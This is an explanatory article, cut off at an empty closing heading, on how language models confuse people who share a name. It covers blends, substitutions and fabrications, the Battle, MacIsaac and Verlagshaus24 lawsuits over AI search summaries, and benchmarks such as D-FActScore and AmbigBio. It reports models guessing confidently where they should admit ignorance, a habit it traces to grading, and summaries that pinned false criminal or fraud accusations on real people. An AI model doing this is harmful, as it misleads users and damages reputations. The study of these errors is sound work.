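# Why language models blend obscure people with famous namesakes, and how to detect it

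## What the error is and how a model comes to answer questions about people

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting it piece by piece. When someone asks one about a person, the answer sometimes describes somebody else with the same name, or mixes the two lives into one. For example, two American sportsmen were called Dick Hanley. One coached football at Northwestern University from 1927 to 1934 and died in 1970, aged 76. The other was born in 1936, won a silver medal in swimming at the Melbourne Olympics and died in 2022. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had Llama-2-13b-chat, a model that Meta released in 2023, write a biography of Dick Hanley. The biography described a single man with the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the coach's death year, 1970.

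No Dick Hanley lived from 1936 to 1970, but nothing in that biography looks wrong. Death at 34 is plausible, and both men have a link to Evanston, Illinois, where the swimmer grew up and Northwestern has its campus. The Wikipedia page of one Hanley or the other also supports each statement, so a fact-checker who goes through the biography claim by claim finds no error, which makes such texts hard to score.

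Chiang and Lee distinguish between entities and individuals. An entity is a real person with a Wikipedia page. An individual is the character whom a reader with no prior knowledge would take the text to be about. The Hanley biography combines two entities into one individual. If the model had written that two men had the name and then described each in turn, the text would have had two entities and two individuals, which would have been correct.

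### Blends, substitutions and fabrications

A namesake is another person with the same or nearly the same name. Suppose two fictional people are named Odile Tarnbrook. One was a celebrated cellist (1931–1998) who recorded the Bach suites in Vienna in 1958. The other, born in 1974, teaches soil chemistry in Leeds. A user asks for a short biography of Odile Tarnbrook, the soil chemist.

The model might answer, "Odile Tarnbrook, born in 1974, is a soil chemist in Leeds who recorded the Bach suites in Vienna in 1958." This is a blend, an answer that joins facts about two or more people as if they were one. The facts cannot all be true of the same person. Here a reader can tell from the answer alone, because the recording is dated sixteen years before the birth. In the Hanley biography, the contradiction shows only when the answer is compared with the records of both men. The test for a blend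 is whether any single person fits everything the answer says about its subject. *Molecular Facts* (2024), a paper on checking generated text, uses the term "entity switch point" for the place in a biography where the sentences so far have all concerned one person and the next claim draws on another.

Or the model might answer: "Odile Tarnbrook (1931–1998) was a cellist, best known for her 1958 recording of the Bach suites." This is a substitution, an answer entirely about the wrong namesake. The test for blends misses it because every detail fits one person. Asking again may not help either, because if the cellist's life is what the model most readily produces after that name, it can give much the same answer every time. The answer is wrong only because the user asked about someone else, so detecting the error requires knowing whom the user meant.

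A third possible answer is "Odile Tarnbrook, born in 1966, is a soil chemist at Ghent and the author of a textbook on peat." Apart from the profession, which the user supplied, none of this is true of either woman. It is a fabrication, an answer whose details are true of nobody with that name. Invented details don't come from one person's life, so they tend to change from one attempt to the next. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Repeating the question may therefore expose a fabrication, though it would not expose a stable substitution, and a model can also give the same invented detail each time.

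Whether an error counts as substitution or fabrication depends on how much the checker knows. If a real Odile Tarnbrook in Ghent wrote about peat and had no Wikipedia page, the third answer would be a substitution, but researchers who relied on Wikipedia would still classify it as a fabrication. With obscure people, this possibility can't be ruled out.

### How facts come to hang on a name

Nobody types facts about people into a language model. They get there as a by-product of training it to predict text. Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, so that an unusual surname may take up several. The model itself consists largely of adjustable numbers, its weights, often billions of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares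 these probabilities with the token that does come next and shifts the weights a little, so that this token would have had a higher probability. Then it moves on. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training drives down is

−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is large whenever the model gave the true next token a low probability. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document one such process from end to end for a family of models whose training data is public. Pretraining there ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens.

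Training a model to predict the next word ties facts to names. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained on biographies of made-up people, with sentences such as "James Frida Zhu currently works for Global Dynamics." The words "currently works for" make it likely that a company comes next, but they fit every company equally well. Only the name narrows it down, so the model can get better at predicting "Global Dynamics" only if its weights change so that this name raises the probability of this employer. The same goes for the birthplace, the university and the other details in the biography.

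Zucchet and colleagues also summarise earlier findings on how a model recalls such a fact. A model is a stack of layers, and it keeps a running internal state at each token's position. An early layer combines the pieces of the name at the position of the last piece. The combined state then acts as a key that retrieves the associations training has attached to it, which are held in the weights of the layers that follow. A late layer selects the association the sentence needs, such as the person's employer rather than their birthplace. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised example. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to thousands of people, but together they activate a single internal feature for Michael Jordan, which in turn activates "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player".

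Michael Jordan also illustrates the problem. A prominent machine learning researcher has the same name, and writers often leave out his middle initial. His name then consists of the same tokens in the same order, so it forms the same key. The model can only tell the two men apart by the surrounding words, such as "Bulls" or "Bayesian", and it has to learn to use those words to select which facts to recall. Training does little to teach this when only a handful of texts mention the rarer person.

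Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) make use of this dependence on names in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They want models that store as few facts as possible and rely on supplied documents instead, so they replace the names in the text with numbered placeholders before pretraining. The numbering holds only within one document, so the same placeholder stands for different people in different documents, and the model has no consistent name to link facts to. This is much like giving everyone thousands of namesakes, and two people who share an ordinary name produce a milder form of the same effect.

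The experiments on how a model uses a name to retrieve stored facts mostly leave out people who share a name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave every invented person a unique name, and so did Zucchet and colleagues, who adapted their biographies. That was sensible for their purposes, but it means their work explains why a name is such a strong cue without showing what a model does when two people have the same one.

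Suppose the training text contains the opening "Odile Tarnbrook was born in" a hundred times with nothing before it, followed ninety times by 1931 and ten times by 1974. The quantity above is smallest when the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 and 1974 a probability of 0.1. In general, the ideal probability for person A's fact is N_A/(N_A + N_B), where N_A and N_B count the texts about each person. A model that draws its next token from these probabilities will give the cellist's birth year nine times in ten. "1931" then becomes part of the context for the rest of the answer, and in the training text that year appears with facts about the cellist. An ideal predictor would therefore keep describing the cellist to the end, so it would produce many substitutions but no blends.

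Real models only approximate this ideal, but the arithmetic suggests that the two errors need different explanations. When the user gives only the name, a difference in the number of texts about each person is enough to produce a substitution. For a blend to occur, the model must also fail to carry its choice of person from the first fact to the next.

### What later training and supplied documents change

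A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual next steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and in preference training, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. Many developers, including those of Olmo 3, also use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet some standard. Laubrock tests an influential view that these steps add little knowledge and mainly teach the model what format and style to use. If that view is right, the model is unlikely to learn the soil chemist's birth year at this stage.

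A model can learn to say "I don't know" or to ask which person the user means, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade their models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never lowers the score. If anything, namesakes strengthen the incentive to guess. When most questions containing a name are about its best-known bearer, a model scores well by always assuming that person is meant, while asking the user to clarify scores nothing.

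So far the model has answered from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents, which is called closed-book answering. With retrieval, software fetches documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separately tests how well models answer from their weights, answer with a search tool, and keep to a document the user provides. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

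The model wrote the Hanley biography from retrieved text. Chiang and Lee searched Wikipedia for the name, put the five best-matching hundred-word passages into the prompt, and instructed the model to use nothing else. They kept the page titles, including labels such as "(swimmer)" that Wikipedia adds to distinguish namesakes, but the model still blended the two men. The example shows what a blend looks like, but it is poor evidence that the two Hanleys are confused in the model's weights, because the facts were in the prompt. Retrieval does not make the name less ambiguous, because a search returns pages about several people who share it, and the model has to keep them apart as it writes. But it does let anyone check which page each fact came from, whereas a closed-book answer has no passages to check.

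### Four rival explanations

Suppose a model has no documents to consult and answers a question about the soil chemist by describing the cellist. This error has at least four possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

Perhaps the model never stored the chemist's facts, because she appears in too few texts or the model is too small, and her name leads only to the cellist. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call this an encoding failure and test for it without examining the model's internals. They cut off a Wikipedia passage just before the fact and have the model complete it, or they replace the last sentence with a direct question. From eight responses they compute g = c/(c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. If g is above 0.5 on either task, they treat the fact as encoded. If the chemist's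 facts fail this test, rewording the question will not bring them out. Adding more detail about her might even turn the substitution into a fabrication, with the model inventing facts about her instead of giving the cellist's.

Alternatively, the model may have stored the facts but be unable to recall them. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a model that completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly because it has memorised the sentence, but cannot answer which city he was born in. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model scores above 0.5 on each of four plain questions, two that ask for the fact directly and two that go from the fact back to its subject. If the model has encoded a fact but still misses this standard even when allowed to reason step by step before answering, the error is a recall failure. Better prompts or more reasoning could help in these cases,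 and more training text might be unnecessary.

This test is harder to interpret for namesakes. The opening of an article about the chemist recreates the context in which the model was trained on the fact, but it also makes clear that the question is about her. If the model now gets her birth year right, either could be the reason. Calderon and colleagues did not face this problem because they discarded any question that had several answers or needed clarification.

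It is also possible that the model recalls the chemist's facts but the cellist's facts override them. The name would then bring up both birth years, 1931 more strongly than 1974, and the words "soil chemist" would not be enough to reverse the order. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) similarly describes recall as selection among competing facts rather than retrieval of one fixed association. In that paper the competing facts held in different years and a date in the prompt settles which one applies, so applying the idea to people who share a name is an extension. This explanation can be tested against missing storage. If 1974 was stored but outcompeted, it should be a runner-up with a fair probability, and weakening the cellist's facts should make it the top answer. If it was never stored, the model's answer would be only a guess even after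 the cellist's facts were removed.

The last explanation is that the question is ambiguous. If the user had asked only "Who is Odile Tarnbrook?", the cellist would be a reasonable reading, and the answer would be correct for most people who ask. The model might hold every fact about the chemist, but nothing in the question would call for them. A better response would ask which woman the user meant or mention that two women have that name. The Hanley prompt also gave only a name, so an accurate biography of either man would have been acceptable. Ambiguity can excuse a substitution but not a blend, which is wrong whichever Hanley the user had in mind.

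## Cases from search engines and chatbots in use

The Hanley biography came from an experiment and harmed nobody. Commercial search engines have produced similar texts about living people and working businesses, and some of these texts have led to court cases. Three of the disputes have a public record. In each, the software fetched web pages and a language model summarised them, so none shows what a model does when it answers from its weights alone.

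### Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle

Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran and aerospace educator in Laurel, Maryland. Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of American citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and was convicted of seditious conspiracy. When the veteran searched for his own name on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, he found a short generated blurb that combined the two men's biographies, according to *Battle v. Microsoft*, an account of the case by the research project Knowing Machines. He sued Microsoft in July 2023.

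On that account the blurb was a blend like the Hanley biography, with each half true of one of the two men.

The two men's first names differ only in the order of two letters, and even careful writers mix them up. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023), a law firm's summary of the complaint, spells the plaintiff's first name "Jeffrey", like the other man's. A program that told the two apart by exact spelling would link that summary to the wrong man.

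No court has ruled on the blurb itself. The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) repeats Battle's allegation that Bing and Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, confused him with "a person of a similar name", but decides only where the dispute should be heard. Battle had held a Microsoft account since December 2003, and the account's terms require arbitration for disputes about Bing and Copilot. On 23 October 2024 the judge therefore ordered arbitration and stayed the lawsuit. No outcome of the arbitration is publicly known.

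### Ashley MacIsaac and another man's convictions

Ashley MacIsaac, a Cape Breton fiddler who has won three Juno Awards, Canada's best-known music prizes, was due to play at Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia in December 2025. Members of the community then complained about what they had read in AI Overview, the generated summary that Google often places above its search results, according to his statement of claim, as reported in Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). The First Nation confronted MacIsaac with the summary and cancelled the concert. It later apologised to him publicly, according to the Canadian radio station CKOM.

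According to the claim, the overview falsely stated that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry.

Press accounts attribute the offences to another man but differ on whether he shares MacIsaac's full name or only his surname, which affects how easily the error can be detected. If there is a second Ashley MacIsaac with these convictions, someone who checks the overview by searching for the name and the crime will find a genuine news report that seems to confirm it. If the men share only a surname, no report about an Ashley MacIsaac would support the claim, and comparing full names would expose the error. The case would then also fall outside the definition of a namesake used so far, because the search engine would have joined two people who share only a surname.

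MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. The Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reported his argument that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the overview, meaning that it should have expected people to pass the text on. He dropped the case before any court tested that argument or established how the overview came about. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) gives the date on his notice of discontinuance as 29 July 2026, and CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026) confirms that he filed it in July.

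### Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag24

The third dispute is the only one in which a court examined the generated text in its judgment. It concerns companies, so it applies to people only by analogy. A Munich publishing house sells its books and magazines through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its subsidiaries publishes under the name GeraMond. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, issued a preliminary injunction (case 26 O 869/26) that bars Google from repeating most of what two AI Overviews had claimed about the firms.

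Both overviews answered a search for "Verlagshaus24" together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview of 20 January 2026 began with "Yes" and attributed dubious business practices to Verlagshaus24, especially subscription traps connected with two other businesses, Medienverlag24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. It added that the shop often changed its name and web address. Six days later, the same search produced a different overview, which described Verlagshaus24 as "also known as" Medienverlag24 and accused the shop of unexpectedly billing people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

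The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. Over those three weeks, the wording and some of the accusations changed, but the central confusion remained.

An AI Overview links to web pages, so the judges at LG München I could compare its text with its sources. They found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with Medienverlag24. The phone-call accusation evidently came from a law firm's warning that the overviews cited, but that article was about someone else. The publishers also submitted a sworn statement that they had no link to the other businesses, and Google offered no evidence to rebut it.

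This case is more complicated than the Battle blurb because the warning about phone calls may well be accurate about the business it described. The overview contained one invented link, the statement that Verlagshaus24 is "also known as" Medienverlag24. No company goes by both names, but the statement made another firm's record look like the publisher's own.

Some of the criticism may have been about the right company. Google pointed to review sites where customers of the publisher complained about undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service. The judges held that anonymous reviews did not prove the overview's accusations, and they barred those statements too. But they refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector, because the publishers had not shown it to be false. The overview thus mixed, in one list, complaints that may have concerned this publisher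 with accusations that belonged to another business.

By the time of the judgment, the same search produced a different overview, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. This is the right way to answer a question about two similar names, like writing that there were two Dick Hanleys and describing each. The change is not evidence of a general fix, though. Google told the court that machine learning had revised the text, and the judges saw no guarantee that the old version would not return.

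The injunction is provisional, and to get one under German law, claimants need only make their facts credible, not fully prove them. So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google disagreed with the injunction and announced an appeal. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as on appeal in June 2026.

Lawyers often discuss the judgment together with a ruling from the same weeks by the Regional Court Berlin II, as Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) does. The applicant in LG Berlin II (2026) relied on trademark law to object to generated texts that, it argued, steered shoppers towards sellers of imitation perfumes. The case did not involve mistaken identity, so it adds no evidence on blends. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) counts two German courts that treat AI answers as the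 platform's own speech, but that count concerns liability, not confusion of names.

### Which way the facts travel

In Battle's case, a private man received the record of a notorious one. We would expect this if the number of texts about each person determines the answer, because the prosecution of a group that tried to join the Taliban presumably produced far more text than a career in aerospace education. The reverse happened to MacIsaac, a celebrity who received the convictions of a man hardly anyone outside the region would have heard of.

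The number of training texts about each man cannot easily explain that. Suppose a model had seen 1,000 texts about the fiddler and ten about another man of the same name. An ideal predictor given only the name would describe the other man in about one answer in a hundred, and those answers would not mention Juno Awards.

Retrieval can make an obscure man more prominent in the prompt than he was in the training data. If a search returns five passages and one reports his trial, he takes up a fifth of the material in the prompt. The search engine chooses passages that match the query, and although fame can affect this choice, the wording of the query can matter more. Someone who types a name followed by "scam" will get pages about scams, and if no such page exists for that name, the nearest match may be a page about someone with a similar name. The Munich overviews are at least consistent with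 this, though the judgment does not describe how Google's software picked its pages. In MacIsaac's case, the public reports do not establish what the people who saw the overview had typed.

Together, the two personal cases count against a rule that the famous person always displaces the obscure one, at least in systems that search the web. They provide little evidence about whether the rule holds when a model answers without searching. Battle's case fits the rule, but it could also have happened because pages about the notorious man ranked high in the search results.

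### How far the cases can be trusted as evidence

The cases show that the error occurs in products with very large audiences, not only in researchers' tests, and that it can do harm. The evidence for harm is strongest in MacIsaac's case, where a named organisation cancelled a concert because of the overview and later apologised. Battle's loss of reputation remains an allegation. The Munich judges found that the accusations could seriously damage the publishers' business, which was all an injunction required, but they did not measure any lost sales.

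The three cases do not show how often these errors occur. The number of disputes that reach the news depends on at least four things: how many searches people make for names, how often the answer mixes up two parties, how often the person affected finds out, and how often that person then sues or talks to a reporter. Only the resulting number of disputes is visible, so three lawsuits would be consistent with an error in one overview out of a hundred, if victims rarely notice, or in one out of ten million.

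The cases that surface are also a skewed sample. All three involve accusations of crime or fraud, which give people a reason to go to court. If an overview credits a dentist with a namesake's university degree, the dentist may never see it and has little cause to complain. The Battle blurb also gave a convicted man somebody else's respectable career, but people don't sue over that kind of error. These disputes therefore don't show that language models are especially prone to passing on criminal records.

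It is also hard to tell which part of the system failed. The search may have fetched a page about the wrong party, or it may have fetched pages about both, as is likely with a common name, and the model then confused them. The model may also have associated the two names before it read anything. The Munich judgment comes closest to an answer. It describes a cited page about the wrong business and a connection that appears in none of the linked pages, which suggests that both the search and the writing went wrong. But some systems add links after generating the text, so the linked pages may not be what the model worked from. The judges did not need to settle this, because for their purposes it was enough that Google offered the service and that the sentence was false.

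To settle it, an investigator would need the exact query, the passages that went into the prompt, the model version and several answers to the same prompt. The public record of the three cases contains none of this, and outsiders have largely lost the chance to collect it, since the Munich search gave different answers within a week. Controlled tests can supply the missing information because the researchers choose the namesakes and give the model its documents.

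## Measuring blended biographies with people who share a name

To count blends, researchers need a score that falls when a blend occurs. The usual score for generated biographies does not. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed it for another problem: a long text is rarely all true or all false. They split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and check every fact separately against a reference source, in their case Wikipedia. For a text y with the list of atomic facts A_y and a source C, the score is

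FActScore(y) = (1/|A_y|) Σ 1[C supports a], summed over all facts a in A_y,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. A model's score is the average over all the biographies it writes, leaving out refusals. When human annotators checked biographies of 183 people in this way, the ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58.3%.

Min and colleagues state that their formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the contents of the source do not conflict or overlap. Namesakes violate the last assumption. Wikipedia supports both "Dick Hanley died in 1970" and "Dick Hanley died in 2022", so either sentence earns a full point whatever the rest of the biography contains, which is how the Hanley blend scored 100%.

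How well a test detects blended biographies depends on which pages the checker can consult. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models with synthetic text, compares each fact only with the Wikipedia article on the person named in the prompt. A blended biography loses points because the namesake's facts are missing from that article. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scores answers twice, first against the subject's own page and then with Wikipedia search results added. The extra pages can confirm true facts that the main article omits, but if the search also returns a namesake's page, the checker may accept the namesake's facts as true of the subject.

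### AmbigBio and a score that groups facts by person

Chiang and Lee built a collection called AmbigBio by drawing 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. Each name belonged to an average of 4.6 people with their own articles. Five models each wrote a biography for every name from five retrieved passages, as in the Hanley example. The models were ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of March 2023), the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, Tulu-2-13b and Vicuna-7b.

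Their corrected score, D-FActScore, adds two steps before the checking. Annotators decide how many people a reader with no prior knowledge would think the text describes, and sort the facts into one group A_i for each. They then link each group to the real person whose Wikipedia page fits it best, and check every fact in the group against that page, C_i, and no other:

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A_y|) Σ_i Σ 1[C_i supports a], where the inner sum runs over the facts a in group A_i.

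A made-up, shortened version of the Hanley biography shows the difference. It contains six facts about what seems to be one man.

| Dick Hanley … | Swimmer's page | Coach's page |
|---|---|---|
| was born in 1936 | supports | does not |
| grew up in Evanston | supports | does not |
| competed as a swimmer | supports | does not |
| won a silver medal in Melbourne | supports | does not |
| coached football at Northwestern | does not | supports |
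| died in 1970 | does not | supports |

One page or the other supports each fact, so FActScore is 6/6, or 100%. D-FActScore treats all six facts as one group. The swimmer's page supports four of them and the coach's page supports two, so D-FActScore assigns the group to the swimmer and the score is 4/6, or 67%. A text that described the two men separately would form two groups, one with four facts about the swimmer and one with two about the coach. All six facts would then be correct, and the score would be 100%.

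The size of the drop is a poor measure of the harm a blend can do. If every fact in a blend of two people fits at least one of them, the better-fitting page must support at least half the facts, so D-FActScore cannot fall below 50%. A single borrowed fact barely lowers the score. The AmbigBio biographies had 21 atomic facts on average, and if one fact in a biography of that length is a namesake's criminal conviction, the score is still 20/21, or 95%.

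### Results by model

Three freelance annotators scored 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee's explanation is that Llama copies sentences from the passages, which keeps each sentence accurate, but rarely makes clear when the text moves on to a different person. ChatGPT usually made clear that it was describing two people.

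The gap between the two scores, which Chiang and Lee read as a measure of blending, probably overstates blending somewhat. Their annotators could use any Wikipedia page to confirm a fact for FActScore but only the linked person's page for D-FActScore, so a true fact that appears only on another page also widens the gap. For example, Min and colleagues found that the page of the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, while Arbore's own page doesn't mention the job. Some of ChatGPT's 6.2-point gap may come from omissions like this, since its two counts of people are nearly equal.

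Those counts are better evidence of blending, but they do not show what share of the biographies were blends, and Chiang and Lee do not report that share. It can be bounded for Llama, whose biographies seemed to describe 1.0 people on average but drew on 1.7. About 70% of them were blends if every blend mixed two people, or about 35% if every blend mixed three. Even these estimates depend on how the annotators counted, because they assigned each fact to a person without looking at its context, and a fact such as "he was American" can fit several namesakes.

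Two annotators labelled the same ten texts from each model to test agreement. They agreed on the number of people described in 90% of the Llama and Tulu texts and all the ChatGPT texts. Agreement on individual facts ranged from 74% for Llama, whose texts had the worst blending, to 85% for Tulu.

Human scoring is slow, so Chiang and Lee also had GPT-3.5 split and group the facts and ChatGPT check them. To link a group to a person, the program tries each person who appears in the retrieved passages and keeps the one whose page supports the largest share of the group's facts. On the same 300 texts, the program ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did. Its count of the people described correlated closely with the annotators' count across texts (0.93), and its D-FActScore correlated less closely with theirs (0.75). But it was too lenient, giving Llama 86.4% where the annotators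 gave 78.4%, and it measured a gap of 8.9 points instead of 16.4.

Chiang and Lee then ran the program on all 500 names. The gap was 8.6 points for the smaller Llama, 8.4 for the larger one, 5.7 for Tulu, 2.3 for Vicuna and 1.5 for ChatGPT. The larger Llama, five times the size of the smaller one, included more people in each text (2.1 instead of 1.6) but didn't separate them much better.

Fame had surprisingly little effect on which person the models described. Chiang and Lee looked at the generated texts that described only one person, although the passages covered several, and compared the namesakes' Wikipedia page views. The models had picked the most-viewed person only 45% to 55% of the time. Choosing at random between two people would give 50%. This fits the lawsuits over search summaries, where fame did not determine whose facts were attributed to whom.

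As with the Hanley biography, these results come from passages supplied to the models and don't measure what models recall from their weights. Everyone in AmbigBio also has a Wikipedia article, so even its "obscure" people are well documented by ordinary standards.

### Tests that compare two bearers of one name

Two earlier tests hold the name constant and vary the fame of the person. They test software that finds pages about a person or decides whom a name refers to, not what chatbots write. Fame has a large effect on that software.

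Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) assembled the AmbER sets in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*. Each set contains questions about several people or things that share a name, such as Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the trombonist. The one with the most Wikipedia page views counts as the best known. Every question contains enough information to identify which one is meant. For example, only the trombonist fits "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" The sets about people cover 2,093 names.

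Chen and colleagues ran four search methods on these questions and recorded how often each ranked the right article first. Bootleg, the most accurate, did so for 77.1% of questions about the best-known person with a given name and 59.1% of questions about the others. Simple word matching did so for 28.2% and 7.3%. The four methods ranked a namesake's article above the right one for 27% to 76% of questions about lesser-known people, compared with 3% to 28% of questions about the best-known person.

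Word matching uses no pretrained language model, yet it also favoured famous people. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because famous people have longer Wikipedia articles, which give a search more words to match. In one task, a program had to supply a missing detail about a person. Working from search results, it scored 38.2 for the best-known person with each name and 32.6 for the others. When Chen and colleagues gave it only the right person's article, it scored 85.0 and 83.5, which narrowed the gap from 5.6 points to 1.5.

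In *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) tested entity linkers, which match a name in a text to an entry in a reference work. Their dataset, ShadowLink, pairs a common entity with a rarer one that shares its name and gives a short snippet of web text about each. They say that the more common entity "overshadows" the other. The dataset is not limited to people, and some snippets use only part of a name, so John Smith and Paul Smith can both appear as "Smith". The MacIsaac case would be similar if the two men shared only a surname.

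All eight linkers did worse on the rarer bearer of a name. AIDA, which did best on rare bearers, had an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.56 for common bearers and 0.35 for rare ones. REL, a newer system, scored 0.54 and 0.21. Two human annotators averaged about 0.95 for both groups, after Provatorova and colleagues excluded the 15% of snippets that were too vague to decide.

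ShadowLink also includes a control group of rare entries with mostly unambiguous names. REL scored 0.91 on these. It failed when a rare entry shared its name with a common one, so rarity alone was not the obstacle.

Provatorova and colleagues identified each linker's default choice for a name by putting the name into sentences that give no clue to who is meant, such as "This reminded me of … today." REL wrongly returned its default for 51% of the snippets about rare bearers of a name, and AIDA did so for 20%. Those snippets contained clues, so the common reading clearly overrode the rare one in these cases, though linkers only choose among entries and do not write.

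### Asking models about several namesakes at once

AmbigBio scores whole biographies, while other tests ask for a single fact, which makes the errors easier to classify. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) has 36,098 questions about people, places and other things that share a name, generated from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. The model receives a passage about each person, place or thing with that name and should report every answer with the full name it belongs to.

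One question is when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 named both men and gave each man's dates. Llama-2-7b blended the two men, answering that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-3.5 gave only the earlier dates, without a first name. Lee and colleagues classify Llama's answer as "merged" and GPT-3.5's as "ambiguous". If the user had meant Joseph, GPT-3.5's answer would be a substitution.

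GPT-4 gave a complete answer to about 38% of the questions and Mistral-7b to about 33%. With two worked examples in the prompt, the figures rose to 58% and 43%. Those examples named each person who shared an ambiguous name. The examples in AmbigBio's prompts described only one person, even when the name was ambiguous, and didn't consistently improve results. Showing a model a properly separated answer seems to help.

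In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) measured how much harder questions about a person become when the prompt also includes passages about their namesakes. They gave 11 models 5,152 questions, first with one person's passage at a time and then with all the namesakes' passages together. With one passage, every model answered at least 91.8% of the questions correctly. With all the passages and no warning about the shared name, Llama 3 70B fell from 97.8% to 83.8%, GPT-3.5 from 97.9% to 36.0% and Qwen1.5 72B from 95.9% to 28.2%.

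These drops do not measure blending, because an answer counted as correct only if it listed every namesake's details. A model could therefore fail in harmless ways. GPT-3.5 often replied that several people had the name and asked which one the user meant. Qwen often answered about one person without mentioning the others, which is worse for a reader who doesn't know there are others.

Processing the passages separately may reduce blending. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes a system that assigns each document to a separate copy of a model. The copies debate, and another model combines their answers. This improved results on a test that mixes ambiguous questions with misinformation and irrelevant text, but the final model can still blend two people in its summary.

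### Newer tests and agents that look people up

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 cover part of the problem, but none repeats AmbigBio on a current model.

*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) comes closest to testing the linking step. It contains 396 pairs of names from sources on the Mongol world, and a model must decide whether each pair refers to one person or two. Some pairs are identical names that belong to different people. *InteractComp* (2025) tests search agents, which are models that run a series of searches on their own. It pairs a target with a similar distractor, builds a question only from what the two have in common, and withholds the details that distinguish them, which the agent can get only by asking. The same method would work for namesakes, with the shared name as part of the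 question.

*PeopleSearchBench* (2026) compares four people-search services on 119 queries. It checks whether the people they return meet the searcher's criteria, not whether a profile combines two people. *SearchAuditor* (2026) documents a case in which an agent settled on the wrong person. The model Kimi-K2.6 had to identify someone from clues about a degree, online abuse and a spouse. It decided that a search result pointed "clearly" to Peter Biar Ajak, but the correct surname was Chikwe. The two men don't share a name, but an agent that settles on an identity this early could make the same mistake with people who do.

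Some developers check for namesakes before gathering any material, because notes on two people are much harder to separate once they are in one file. *mimeo* (2026) describes a program that turns an expert's public writings into instructions for an AI agent. The program first runs one web search and has a model judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, or the program stops if no user is present.

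### From a score to a detector

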